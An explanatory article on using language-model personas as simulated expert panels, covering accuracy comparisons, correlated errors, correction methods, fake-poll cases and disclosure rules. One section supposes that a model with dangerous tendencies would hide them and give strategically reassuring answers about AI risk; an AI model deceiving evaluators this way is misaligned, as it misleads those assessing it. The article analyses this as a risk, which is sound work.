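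Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning. When they reworded the question and ran it again, every persona's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000. Being able to rerun a question is an advantage of the method, because few organisers could reconvene a human panel over one unclear sentence. However, Lorenz and Fritz knew to look for a problem because they had human answers to compare with. Without those answers, the low figures might have looked like a consensus, since the written reasons Opus 4.1 gave for its estimates did not mention the multiplication, which appeared only in its longer reasoning.

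Outside cybersecurity, Lorenz and Fritz compared simulated and human experts on sea-level rise. They used a 2019 study in which 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would add to sea levels, and compared five personas on each model with the 14 specialists whose answers they could use. For 2050 under high warming, the human median was 120 millimetres and both models' medians were about 65. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the human median, while Opus 4.1's was much closer to the human one. The gap is more surprising because both models may have seen the original study in training.

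The researchers then added ice measurements from after 2018 to GPT-5.1's evidence. These departed from the earlier trend by a total of about 0.4 millimetres, less than the margins of error. GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%, and its estimate for 2300 under high warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. The new evidence did change the panel's estimates, but it isn't clear that a few years of melting close to the earlier trend should change a forecast for 2300 by 237 millimetres. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the size of the change was right.

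### Why five personas are not five experts

Personas are supposed to provide the variety that a human panel gets from people with different careers. Lorenz and Fritz measured how much variety they provide in the ransomware study:

| Comparison | Average difference before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same persona, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

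Before feedback, changing the model mattered twice as much as changing the persona, and after feedback it mattered almost nine times as much. In the malware study, replacing the five specialist personas with five identical "superforecaster" personas moved the estimates by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1.

A rough calculation turns the table into an effective number of experts. Suppose each answer combines a tendency that belongs to the model with a smaller deviation that belongs to the persona, and that their typical sizes are in the ratio 4.8 to 2.4. The correlation between two personas on one model is then

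4.8² / (4.8² + 2.4²) = 0.8

By the earlier formula for correlated experts, five such personas count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent answers. After feedback, the correlation is 0.99 and the five count as 1.0. Even a thousand personas with a correlation of 0.8 would count as less than 1.3.

These numbers are probably too generous because they count only the errors on which the two models differ. An error that both models make, such as misreading the ransom question, doesn't appear in either row of the table. It makes more sense to count five personas on one model as one source consulted five times. The repetition still helps somewhat because it averages out random variation between runs.

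The largest test of personas had a similar result. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) gave GPT-4o 2,368 descriptions of economists and had it answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, which about 56 people answer each round. The median persona was about as accurate as the median person, but the personas' forecasts varied much less. The standard deviation for forecasts of next year's inflation was typically 0.04 percentage points among the personas and 0.24 among the people. For long-term unemployment, it was 0.02 among the personas and 0.58 among the people. In most cases, the middle half of the personas gave exactly the same number.

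The researchers also ran the survey 100 times with no persona, and the average error changed by only 0.01 points. They had removed any persona who sounded sceptical or optimistic, which may have made this result more likely. A panel that includes a committed pessimist might well show more spread, but its organisers would have chosen that spread, much as the author of a randomly generated panel chooses the probabilities.

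Feedback between simulated panellists needs particular care. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, rebuilt 100 human discussion groups with language models and gave each simulated member one real participant's initial answer. In a follow-up analysis of 98 of the groups, the simulated groups reached full agreement more often than the human groups, by 34 percentage points with ordinary chat models and 44 with reasoning models. Agreement did not indicate that a group had found the right answer. About a fifth of the people never wrote anything, whereas the simulated members almost always did, but the gap was nearly the same in a second follow-up analysis that allowed for this difference.

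Human experts also move towards the group. In the ransomware study, the spread of their answers fell by about a quarter between rounds, on Lorenz and Fritz's measure, while Opus 4.1's spread fell by about 60%. GPT-5.1's spread had little room to fall because its personas began with about a seventh of the human spread. Lorenz and Fritz suggest judging uncertainty from first-round answers and differences between models, which seems much safer than using the final spread.

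Organisers can get more variety by using several models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review, reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model. It also reports better results when each panellist received different evidence. But different models share a lot of training data and make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labelling pairs of sentences were worth only about two independent judges.

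### Tests in other fields

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 language models' answers to 885 economic propositions with nearly 46,000 responses from 179 leading economists. Each model answered every proposition once and did not take on different personas. The best, Gemini 3.0 Flash, chose the economists' most common answer 64.6% of the time, and the worst, Grok 4.1, did so 45.2% of the time. Most misses were small. GPT-5.2, for example, was within one category of the most common answer on 96% of the propositions.

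The models did worst where economists disagreed with one another. This is a problem for AI risk, since organisers most need a panel when the answer is in dispute. The models also rarely chose "strongly agree", which made up only 0.1% of their responses but 13.1% of the economists'. If models also underuse the top category on a severity scale, they will put too little weight on "catastrophic", although nobody seems to have tested this. The models rated their certainty at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.8 for the economists.

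Results for forecasts of the American economy looked more encouraging at first. Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, built personas from the education, jobs and employers of real forecasters and ran them on GPT-4o mini. The simulated forecasts of economic output and unemployment were more accurate than the human ones in 63% to 81% of past surveys, depending on the measure and how far ahead the forecast was.

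However, the prompts included the human panel's previous median forecasts. When the researchers removed the personas, the current economic data and finally those medians, errors in forecasting economic output rose by 53% to 757%. They conclude that such models should augment human forecasters rather than replace them. In 2024, after the model's training data ended, the human median was often more accurate, though four quarters are too few to be conclusive. AI catastrophe is harder still to forecast, because there is no series of past outcomes to learn from.

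In the summer of 2025, ten language models also went through the steps of a SHELF elicitation. Each worked from a dossier of evidence on two questions, including the length of the largest living giant squid. All ten gave coherent first judgements, and their final medians for the squid ranged from about 12 to 18 metres. When asked to check and revise their judgements, about half of the models sometimes changed their numbers in a way that contradicted their own reasoning. The test provides more evidence about coherence than accuracy, but these errors matter because revision is an important part of most elicitation protocols.

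In a study closer to AI risk, *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) surveyed six people who monitor company networks for attacks, then had six models play the same six people. The models' answers differed from the human answers about as much as they differed from one another, and they tended towards moderate, textbook views.

Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the researchers also compared the models with eight annual industry surveys between 2017 and 2025. The professionals' answers changed over the years, and the models' answers did not reflect those changes. A panel with this weakness would be a poor way to track AI risk, which changes quickly. Giarimpampa and colleagues recommend using models to test questionnaires and suggest hypotheses, but not to replace experts.

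### Do newer models come closer?

Publication dates are a poor guide to how current these results are, because some recent papers tested old models:

| Study | Published | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen and colleagues | February 2025 | Mainly GPT-4o mini |
| Iadisernia and Camassa | November 2025 | GPT-4o |
| Murray and colleagues | December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Gürdal and Torul | March 2026 | 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
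| Lorenz and Fritz | 2026 | GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 Maverick |
| Giarimpampa and colleagues | August 2026 | Mainly GPT-4o, GPT-4, DeepSeek, Gemini Flash and two small Llama models |

The comparisons in the table don't include the considerably stronger models that companies have released since March 2026. These later models are probably more accurate. One had matched superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark by July 2026, and Murray and colleagues expect risk estimates to improve along with general ability.

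But more capable models have not always matched human experts more closely. In Gürdal and Torul's test, GPT-4o, released in 2024, matched the economists' most common answer 61.4% of the time, and GPT-5.2 matched it 63.6% of the time. Grok 4.1 did much worse than its predecessor, which had matched it 59.0% of the time. Extended reasoning might have improved these results, but it was mostly switched off. In Shao's experiment, though, the reasoning models overstated agreement more than the chat models did.

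A close match with human experts may also become a worse measure of quality as models improve. If a model became better than specialists at estimating risk, its answers would differ from theirs where the specialists were wrong. On questions without known answers, readers couldn't tell whether the model or the specialists were wrong. A better model also doesn't make its personas more independent, and a panel's agreement is weaker evidence if its members share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that research on AI forecasting has focused on accuracy rather than on whether different models make the same errors.

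### Correcting model answers with a small human sample

Organisers can use answers from a few human experts to correct a large set of model answers. Suppose they want to know the average probability that 1,025 specialists would give for some harm. They pick 25 of the specialists at random and get an answer from each. They also have a model predict all 1,025 answers from each person's field and job.

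The 25 real answers average 18%. The model's predictions for the same 25 people average 28%, so it overestimated by 10 points. Its predictions for the other 1,000 people average 30%. Subtracting the 10 points gives a corrected estimate of 20%.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested a more general version of this correction:

estimate = λ × (average prediction for the others) + average of (real answer − λ × prediction)

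The second average covers only the people who answered. The number λ sets how much the formula relies on the model, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the full correction above). The best value depends on how well the model predicts which individuals will give high or low answers. The next table assumes a standard deviation of 15 points for real answers and 10 points for predictions, with a correlation of 0.3 between them.

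| λ | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (human answers only) | 18.0% | 3.0 points |
| 0.44 (the best value here) | 18.9% | 2.9 points |
| 1 (full correction) | 20.0% | 3.1 points |

In this example, a thousand model answers improve the result about as much as two more human experts would. Relying on the model fully is slightly worse than ignoring it. If the correlation were 0.9 instead, the full correction would have a standard error of 1.5 points, and the 25 people would give an estimate about as precise as nearly 100 people would without the model. The method is therefore useful when the model can predict differences between individuals, but the narrow spread of most language-model panels suggests that it often can't.

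Krsteski and colleagues found modest gains in practice. They used four small models, including GPT-4o mini, to simulate surveys about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. Without correction, the averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on how the researchers produced the answers. With 100 human responses and a well-chosen λ, the errors fell to about 3% to 5%. Most of that improvement came from the human responses, since a random sample of 100 people is unbiased by itself. Adding the models' answers helped as much as surveying 1% to 7% more people on average, and 14% more in the best case.

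The correction applies only to the average, not to individual answers, and it can make the estimate worse for some groups. In the diet survey, it reduced the error for most groups but increased it for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%. It brings the estimate closer to what experts would say on average, so any mistake the experts share remains. It also requires respondents to be a random sample, which is hard to achieve when most experts decline.

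The same idea could help with risk models like SaferAI's. Organisers can't safely use the human answers about ransomware to correct the language model's answers on the other eight scenarios, because its bias may be different for phishing or espionage. It would be better for the experts to answer a random selection of questions from all nine scenarios. They would do no more work, and the organisers would learn how far the language model's answers differ from human ones across the whole set.

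## Why does presenting generated answers as expert opinion do harm?

Presenting generated answers as expert opinion does harm because readers then trust a figure in the belief that experts gave it, when a model did. Publishing a language-model panel's estimates is fine as long as readers know what they are. In its cybercrime study, for example, SaferAI told readers which numbers came from its nine experts and which came from a model.

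An open simulation, a hidden one and a fabrication can look identical on a chart:

| | Where the numbers came from | What readers believe |
|---|---|---|
| Openly labelled simulation | A program | A program produced them |
| Undisclosed simulation | A program | People answered |
| Fabrication | Someone made them up | People answered |

An undisclosed simulation may still contain real information if a language model wrote the answers. A fabrication contains at most its author's guess, and so does a randomly generated panel, which is therefore also a fabrication when presented as a survey of experts. Fabrication also requires someone to lie, but a simulation can lose its label by accident when somebody copies the figure without the explanation.

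The main cases below come from opinion polling, so they are only analogies for AI risk panels. Polls and elicitations have different aims, but readers of both rely on the claim that real people answered.

### A maternal health poll without respondents

In March 2026, the news site Axios published a story about maternal health that cited a finding that most people trust their doctors and nurses. The finding came from Aaru, a New York company that predicts opinions by simulating people with AI, as Key reported in *It's kind of like magic* (2026). Axios had not told its readers this. It later added an editor's note saying the story had been "updated to note that Aaru is an AI simulation research firm", as Tangermann quotes in *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*.

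The document behind the story makes the mistake easy to understand. Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) has "poll" in its title and describes the answers of "respondents". It reports that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious problem, and that 51.1% of Black respondents are extremely concerned about it, compared with 28.8% of White respondents. Only a section at the end explains that Aaru simulates "thousands of individuals built from real demographic and behavioral data". That section also calls Aaru's data exceptionally accurate and says its approach avoids problems such as bias and respondent fatigue, but gives no supporting figures.

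Another finding is that nearly 60% of respondents report complications in pregnancy or childbirth, either their own or those of someone close to them. The respondents were simulated, so nobody reported anything. A model might predict quite well how many Americans would say this, especially if real surveys have included a similar question. But the finding is false even if 60% is exactly right, because it is a claim that people described something that had happened in their lives. The statement "12 of our experts have seen a model give dangerous advice" would be false in the same way in a risk report whose experts were personas.

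FiftyPlusOne, a website that averages election polls, excludes any poll with AI-generated respondents, even one that also includes human interviews. In *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), the site accepts that simulations are useful for many purposes and may come close to real opinion, but it thinks a poll has to measure opinion by asking people.

### Median Strategies

In the second case, an unknown organisation called Median Strategies posted at least three election polls online in August 2026, without any real simulation behind them. One put the mayor of Los Angeles, Karen Bass, about 12 points ahead of Nithya Raman, a city council member. Bass's campaign shared the poll as evidence that it was "gaining momentum", and the California Post covered it. Another gave Francesca Hong a 23-point lead in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, which David Crowley won by half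 a point, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America*.

Median admitted on 17 August that it had made up the results, after a Los Angeles Times reporter asked to speak to its pollster. Before closing its website, it described the project as a "short-term social experiment" in how unverified polls spread. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) noted that nobody yet knew who was behind Median. The Guardian soon traced the website to Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old recent graduate. Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls* relays his account that he ran Median alone, built the site with AI and wanted to see whether fake polls would spread. He apologised to the campaigns of Bass, Raman and Hong.

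The measurable effects were small. On Kalshi, a site where people bet on events, the price of a contract on a Bass victory rose from about 63 to 65 cents within 15 minutes. On Polymarket, a similar site, about 20 accounts traded thousands of contracts in Bass's favour shortly after the campaign's post, in a market where a typical trade that week had been under $10. The Wisconsin and Nevada polls had no discernible effect on either site. Prakash denied betting on the races, and Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reports that the companies found no trades by him on them.

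The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, condemned the fabrication two days after the admission. AAPOR (2026) objected that "no individuals responded to survey questions." It said that intentionally misleading the public is a serious breach of ethics and advised journalists to ask about methods, especially when a result is surprising. Its president, Mary Losch, asked people not to confuse this kind of fraud with legitimate polling.

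AAPOR's statement doesn't depend on how wrong the polls were. If Hong had won by 23 points, the Wisconsin poll would have been just as fraudulent, although far fewer people would have been misled about the race.

### If the estimate is accurate, does the label matter?

An accurate estimate seems useful whoever made it. A regulator who needs to know how many ransomware attacks to expect next year should prefer a good estimate from a model to a bad one from a panel of specialists. This is a good reason to publish model estimates, but a much weaker defence of presenting them as expert opinion.

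"Twenty experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%" is both an estimate of the risk and a claim about what 20 people believe. If the experts don't exist, the claim about their beliefs is false even if the estimate is accurate. Officials often want to know what specialists think and how much they disagree, and generated answers presented as expert opinion leave them without that information while making it appear that they have it.

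Readers also need a way to tell whether an estimate is accurate. Joseph Wright, who co-founded a company that builds simulations, told Key that the word "synthetic" unfairly suggests fakery and that simulated opinion will earn trust by being right repeatedly. He compared it to the weather forecast: "Everyone notices that when it says it'll rain, it mostly does." This is a reasonable hope for consumer research, and perhaps for predicting how AI agents will score on a benchmark. But there is no record of similar catastrophes against which to check an estimated 10% chance of one, so readers have to judge the estimate largely by its source.

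Presenting generated answers as expert opinion leads readers to judge them by the wrong standard. Readers of a human panel's results know to ask about overconfidence and about who declined the invitation. When a language model generated the results, readers should worry about narrow ranges, a bias particular to one model, and five personas all misreading the question. They can allow for these faults only if they know which kind of panel produced the results.

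**The sample size.** A number of experts also tells readers how far to move from their own view. Suppose a reader puts some risk at 2% and considers this view worth as much as the views of two independent experts. The reader then learns that a panel of 50 put the risk at 10%, and averages the two figures, weighting the panel by its effective number of independent experts. The earlier formula gives these results if each answer, taken alone, is equally good:

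| What the 50 answers are | Independent experts they are worth | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts whose errors are unrelated | 50 | 9.7% |
| Experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 | 3.2 | 6.9% |
| Personas on one model, with a correlation of 0.8 | 1.2 | 5.1% |

A reader who takes "50 experts" at face value shifts their own estimate almost all the way to the panel's figure, although 50 personas would justify shifting it less than halfway. A careful reader who allows for the mistakes that real experts share is misled less, but still by almost two percentage points. FiftyPlusOne makes the same objection to simulated polls, whether they have 500 or 50,000 respondents.

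If the model's 10% happens to be correct, the deceived reader ends up closer to the truth than an informed one would, but only by luck. The same false label on a bad estimate would have moved the reader just as far in the wrong direction.

When an expert on a human panel gives a surprising answer, the organisers can ask that person to explain it, even if the published table shows only codenames. A language model can also explain its answers at any time, but its explanation may leave out the step that matters, as happened with the misread question about ransom payments. People give misleading accounts of their reasoning too, but an expert may be able to describe an attack they investigated, while a model given the persona of a former intelligence analyst has no such experience to draw on.

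Few human experts suffer for a bad forecast, so it is easy to overstate how much responsibility they bear. When a simulation is openly labeled as one, the person who chose the model and wrote the prompts can answer for the result. If it is presented as a real panel, that responsibility is assigned to people who don't exist, and an official who asks who stands behind the 10% estimate is referred to the panel instead of to that person.

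An invented panel of anonymous experts is also harder to expose than a fake citation that names a real person, because nobody can come forward to say that they never took part. In 2025, the White House published its "MAHA" report on children's health, and reporters found that several of the studies it cited did not exist. AI experts thought a program had generated some of the citations, according to Daily Herald's *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*. One citation listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as an author, so she was able to dispute it. She told the news outlet NOTUS that it was "not a real paper", as The Blaze's *White House moves to correct apparent errors in landmark MAHA report* recounts.

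### When a later review counts the panel as human

A mislabelled result can also distort later reviews that pool it with real expert panels. Suppose a reviewer finds three human panels on the same risk, with 20, 30 and 50 members and averages of 4%, 6% and 5%. Weighting the panels by size gives 5.1%. A fourth report gives an average of 12% from what it describes as 300 experts, but a program wrote all the answers. Including it raises the pooled figure to 10.3%, and the review now appears to summarise the views of 400 people.

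The reply about accuracy has some merit here, because if the true figure is 12%, the fourth report improves the average. But the reviewer could also have used the model's estimate if it had been honestly labeled. Counting it as one of four equally weighted sources would give 6.8%. With the false label, the reviewer can't choose whether to count it this way.

Generated answers can also repeat the studies they seem to confirm. If a language model's training data includes a human panel's estimate of 5%, and its personas then answer 5%, the reviewer sees two studies that agree when there is only one. FiftyPlusOne worries about a loop in which simulations learn from polls that already include simulated answers. It also cites a study in which every language model tested overestimated how favourably Americans viewed Kamala Harris in 2024. Averaging the models' answers would not have removed this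 error, because they all erred in the same direction.

Invented data has already entered polling averages. The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne had kept Median's polls out of their databases because Median didn't say who ran it and ignored their questions. Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, warned at the time that Median might have been included if it had given plausible answers. Two months later, another firm, Wedgewood Polls, got in by giving plausible answers.

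Wedgewood gave the aggregators two names and described its methods and funding. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton explain in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data* (2026) that FiftyPlusOne confirmed one of the two people had worked in polling before. More than a dozen of Wedgewood's polls appeared in the databases of FiftyPlusOne and the New York Times. They also fed into the averages of Decision Desk HQ and Silver Bulletin, according to Roth Smith (2026) in *How Wedgewood's sham polls fooled the media*. A photo caption in that article says a candidate in Michigan's Democratic primary withdrew because of Wedgewood's polling, which, if true, did far more damage than a two-cent movement in a betting market.

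FiftyPlusOne eventually became suspicious of Wedgewood's poll of Mississippi's Senate race. Wedgewood supplied the raw data on request, but the sample matched the state's population surprisingly well for an opt-in online survey. FiftyPlusOne paid $900 to run the same questionnaire through the same survey provider. Clement (2026), in *Another fraudulent pollster is out of business*, reports that the transaction numbers gave the fraud away. People who finished later had higher numbers in the real data, but the numbers in Wedgewood's file were unrelated to finishing time. Wedgewood admitted on 20 October that it had fabricated its polls, and it too called this an experiment.

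An AI risk panel would be harder to check this way. FiftyPlusOne could buy a comparison sample of Mississippians for a few hundred dollars, but nobody sells a ready-made sample of biosecurity specialists. Two honest panels can also disagree by a factor of ten, so an odd result wouldn't prove much.

### AI systems estimating AI risk

A further problem with language-model panels on AI risk is that the tool making the estimate is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. Jackson and colleagues call this epistemic circularity, and expect it to matter more as models become more capable and better at recognising evaluations, since their answers may then become biased or even strategic.

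A small calculation shows how bad this could be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous tendencies and would hide them. Such a model always says that the risk from models like itself is low. A model with nothing to hide says so 80% of the time. After a reassuring answer, the chance that the model is hiding something is

0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 12%

The reassuring answer slightly raises the estimated probability of danger. The numbers are invented, but this holds whenever a model with something to hide is more likely than other models to give a reassuring answer.

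Circularity is a problem even if the model isn't scheming, because it may misjudge what AI models can do. In SaferAI's study, the model sometimes reasoned that AI tools would hinder attackers. That could be a sensible judgement or a blind spot, and asking four more personas on the same model won't reveal which.

Some human experts also have conflicts of interest, such as the MIT panel members who worked at AI companies. But readers can find out where experts work and recalculate the average without those who have conflicts. Readers who know that an estimate came from a model can treat it with suspicion or compare models from several developers, but they have no reason to do either if it is labelled as expert opinion.

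The problem is also much worse for some questions than for others. A model's estimate of the share of small companies that pay ransoms has little apparent bearing on the model itself, whereas its estimate of the chance that AI systems will deceive their evaluators is close to a statement about itself. Jackson and colleagues don't think circularity rules out model estimates, particularly when human experts are so scarce, but they ask for rigorous validation, several methods, and human oversight of automated estimates.

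### The legitimacy of human judgement

Even a model that forecasts better than people may persuade fewer policymakers. Jackson and colleagues point out that human expert judgement carries an institutional legitimacy that automated systems may lack, whatever their accuracy. Jon Nash, whose company Prime Radiant is building tools that generate synthetic respondents, made a similar point to Key, saying, "In a policy context, there's very little appetite for anything synthetic". His remark is more believable because he has a commercial reason to say the opposite.

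Some of this is probably prejudice that may fade as models build up a record, but part of it seems justified. When a regulator uses a risk estimate to block a product, the company will want to challenge the estimate, and the public will want to know that the company didn't influence it. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop stressed that an estimate's legitimacy depends partly on whether people see the process as independent and open to challenge. They also thought that an organisation shouldn't audit a developer to which it sells services. A panel that runs on a developer's own model and assesses that developer's products would raise a similar concern.

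Presenting generated answers as expert opinion exploits the trust that genuine panels have earned. If someone discovers the deception, those panels may lose some of that trust. A politician who dislikes an estimate of AI risk could point to the fake panel and ask why anyone should believe the real one. Losch's request not to confuse fraud with legitimate polling was an attempt to prevent this reaction.

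### Does admitting the use of AI cost trust?

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants for *The transparency dilemma* (2025). In all of them, people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that trust fell by 16% when students learned that a professor had used AI for grading, by 18% when investors learned that a firm had used it in advertisements, and by 20% when clients learned that a graphic designer had used it.

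Trust fell even when the disclosure said that the AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed it. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. A favourable view of technology reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. But trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann tested why disclosing AI use reduces trust. In their experiment, disclosure made a person's way of working seem less typical, which made the person seem less committed, then less authentic, and so less trustworthy. These reactions concern the person more than the quality of the work. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a review of earlier studies, describes a similar result in which readers trusted a text's quality equally with or without an AI label, but thought its creator less qualified when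 it had one. Readers could therefore think less of an organiser who discloses using a language-model panel, even if they thought its estimates were fine.

Other experiments are less discouraging. Prajod (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people news stories with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust scores and subscriptions fell only with the detailed disclosure. Readers checked sources more often after either kind, which is good if the aim is to help them judge the story for themselves. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) reports that disclosure had both positive and negative effects in a study of advertising, and notes that the evidence it reviews comes only from American, Dutch and British samples.

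The penalty for disclosing AI use may also depend on how much of the work the AI did. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems that review research papers. None of them marked papers down for disclosing AI assistance, but some did when the disclosure said that an AI agent had run the experiments under the authors' review, and all did when it said that AI had done all the work. If human readers react similarly, a panel made up entirely of personas would lose the most by disclosing that its answers were generated.

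None of these experiments involved a risk assessment. Policymakers reading about an AI catastrophe might react more strongly than students hearing about grading, or they might care more about the method and less about the organiser's effort.

### Why concealment can pay

Together, the two findings about trust create an awkward incentive. Let *d* be the trust that an organiser loses by disclosing a generated panel, *c* the larger loss from being found out, and *q* the chance of being found out. An organiser who cares only about trust will hide the panel if

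*q* × *c* < *d*

If *d* is 18%, the amount by which investors' trust fell, and exposure would reduce trust by 40%, hiding the panel is in the organiser's interest as long as the chance of exposure is below 45%. Even if exposure destroyed all trust, hiding the panel would be in the organiser's interest at any chance below 18%. Median's polls lasted only days, but Wedgewood deceived professional aggregators with more than a dozen polls, and an anonymous panel on an unverifiable question might well go undetected for longer.

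Organisers with no reputation have even less reason to be honest. Clement writes that the people behind Median and Wedgewood have faced no public accountability, although Prakash gave his name and apologised. For an established institute, *c* is larger and may include grants, staff and access to officials, so the same calculation can favour honesty. Most researchers also care about more than trust, and wouldn't lie about a panel even if the calculation favoured it.

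The incentive has a milder effect on honest people, who become vague. Participants in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) saw disclosure as an honour system, because nobody could verify the statements, and some thought it risky. One would "keep it high level", and another would mention AI only if its use had been substantial. Prajod's result suggests that being vague is a sensible way to protect trust. But vague disclosure is nearly useless for a risk estimate, because "we used AI tools in our analysis" could mean that AI checked the spelling or that it invented 30 specialists.

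Schilke and Reimann point out that people who follow the rules are penalised, while those who say nothing keep their readers' trust. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), they suggest two ways to change this. Strictly enforcing mandatory disclosure would raise *q*, and a culture that treats AI use as normal would lower *d*. For expert panels, lowering *d* currently looks more promising. If officials were willing to treat an openly labelled simulation as one fallible source, its organisers would have much less to gain by calling it a panel of experts.

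## How can a reader tell what kind of panel produced a figure?

A reader needs to know a panel's provenance, the record of who or what produced each answer, when and how, to tell whether the panel was human or simulated. Professional bodies have set out what that record should contain, but few of their rules bind the people who publish AI risk assessments.

### What reporting rules require

AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which members of the American pollsters' association amended in June, has the clearest rules on generated answers. It defines participants as human beings and explicitly excludes AI-generated responses. Words such as "poll" and "survey" imply that the data come mainly from people, so researchers should not use them for AI-generated data. A study may mix real and generated cases if it identifies the generated ones. It must also report the number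 of human responses, which is probably the most useful number a reader can ask for, because it is zero for a simulated panel.

The code's ban on fabricating data covers an author who presents random draws as people's answers. Its sentences about AI don't literally apply, since a random-number generator isn't AI.

Researchers must publish most of the details with the results and supply others within 30 days of a request, but they may hold back the dataset for up to a year. A reader therefore has reason to be suspicious if the results come without a description of how the panel was recruited, but not if the dataset is missing in the first few months.

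AAPOR also commissioned a task-force report, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), which requires researchers to disclose what AI did, how many people responded, and how humans validated and oversaw the AI's work. The task force sees particularly serious risks in using AI-generated responses for anything beyond clearly labelled pretests, pilots and exploratory work. SaferAI arguably stays within that limit in its cybercrime study, because it calls the results illustrative.

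Two checklists cover Delphi studies. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024), in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, list 35 items for reports on consensus methods in health research. They wrote it because such reports often left out how the organisers chose the panel, how many people answered each round, how anonymity worked and what feedback the panel saw. ACCORD's creators say they don't intend it for fields outside health, although a companion paper, *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, suggests that researchers in related fields may find it useful. Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues (2024), in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, offer a 38-item checklist called DELPHISTAR, which fits AI risk better because it includes the social sciences.

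None of these documents is legally binding. AAPOR's members pledge to follow its code, and AAPOR expects all other survey researchers to follow it too, but a think tank that never joined hasn't made that pledge. The checklists are recommendations, and *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* notes that no Delphi guideline is widely adopted yet. A journal, funder or government agency could require researchers to follow any of these documents before it publishes or uses their AI risk estimates. Until then, readers mostly have to ask for the details themselves.

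### What to ask for

| Ask for | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Recruitment and response figures | How many people the organisers invited, through which channels, and how many answered each round |
| Dates | When each round took place |
| Eligibility rules | What counted as expertise, and who checked it |
| Participants | Names, or an outsider who can confirm that the experts exist |
| Ethics review | The committee's name and reference number |
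| Exact questions | Full wording, definitions, scales and background material |
| Individual-level data | One row per expert, with names removed |
| Written reasons | The experts' own words, and how the organisers selected any excerpts |
| Changes between rounds | Each expert's answers before and after feedback |
| Code | The program that turned the answers into the published figures |

Recruiting a real panel involves many refusals, and some people who agree later drop out, so a report of 50 busy specialists with no refusals or dropouts should raise questions. Gattrell and colleagues invited 133 people to the panel that developed ACCORD, and 72 agreed. Niederberger and colleagues invited 1,072, of whom 91 completed the first round and 56 the third. Giarimpampa and colleagues cite an average response rate of about 44% for online surveys in general.

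A reader can check whether the dates are consistent, since an expert who answered in March can't have cited an incident from the following June. An ethics approval number is also useful because the committee that issued it can confirm it. The University of Oxford's committee, for example, approved the ACCORD project under the number R81767/RE001. But some real panels have no ethics approval, particularly if the organisers work at a company or think tank without a committee.

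An organiser can invent almost everything in the table. A program that writes 30 answers can also write 30 sets of reasons and a plausible second round. The fake pollster Wedgewood handed over raw data when asked. The most useful details are therefore those that someone outside the organisation can confirm, such as a named participant or a survey company's records.

For a simulated panel, the questions are different:

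- Which model and version wrote the answers, and on what dates?
- What were the full prompts, including the personas?
- How many times did the authors run the program, and did they discard any runs?
- For random draws, what probabilities did the author choose, and what was the random seed?
- Did a person review the output, and what did they change?

Changing the model or rerunning the program can change a simulated panel's result considerably. A random seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and anyone who uses the same code and seed will get the same draws. Language model output is harder to reproduce because it can vary between runs and companies update the models, so researchers should also save the raw answers. Human reviewers can catch absurd values, but the estimates they accept still come from the model.

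### Signs that a program wrote the answers

If every expert answered every question, a reader might wonder whether the experts were real, though the form may not have allowed skipping. If 30 people are each asked 20 questions and have a 2% chance of skipping any one of them, the chance that nobody skips anything is 0.98⁶⁰⁰, or about one in 180,000. Niederberger and colleagues didn't allow skipping, but let experts choose "cannot evaluate this item".

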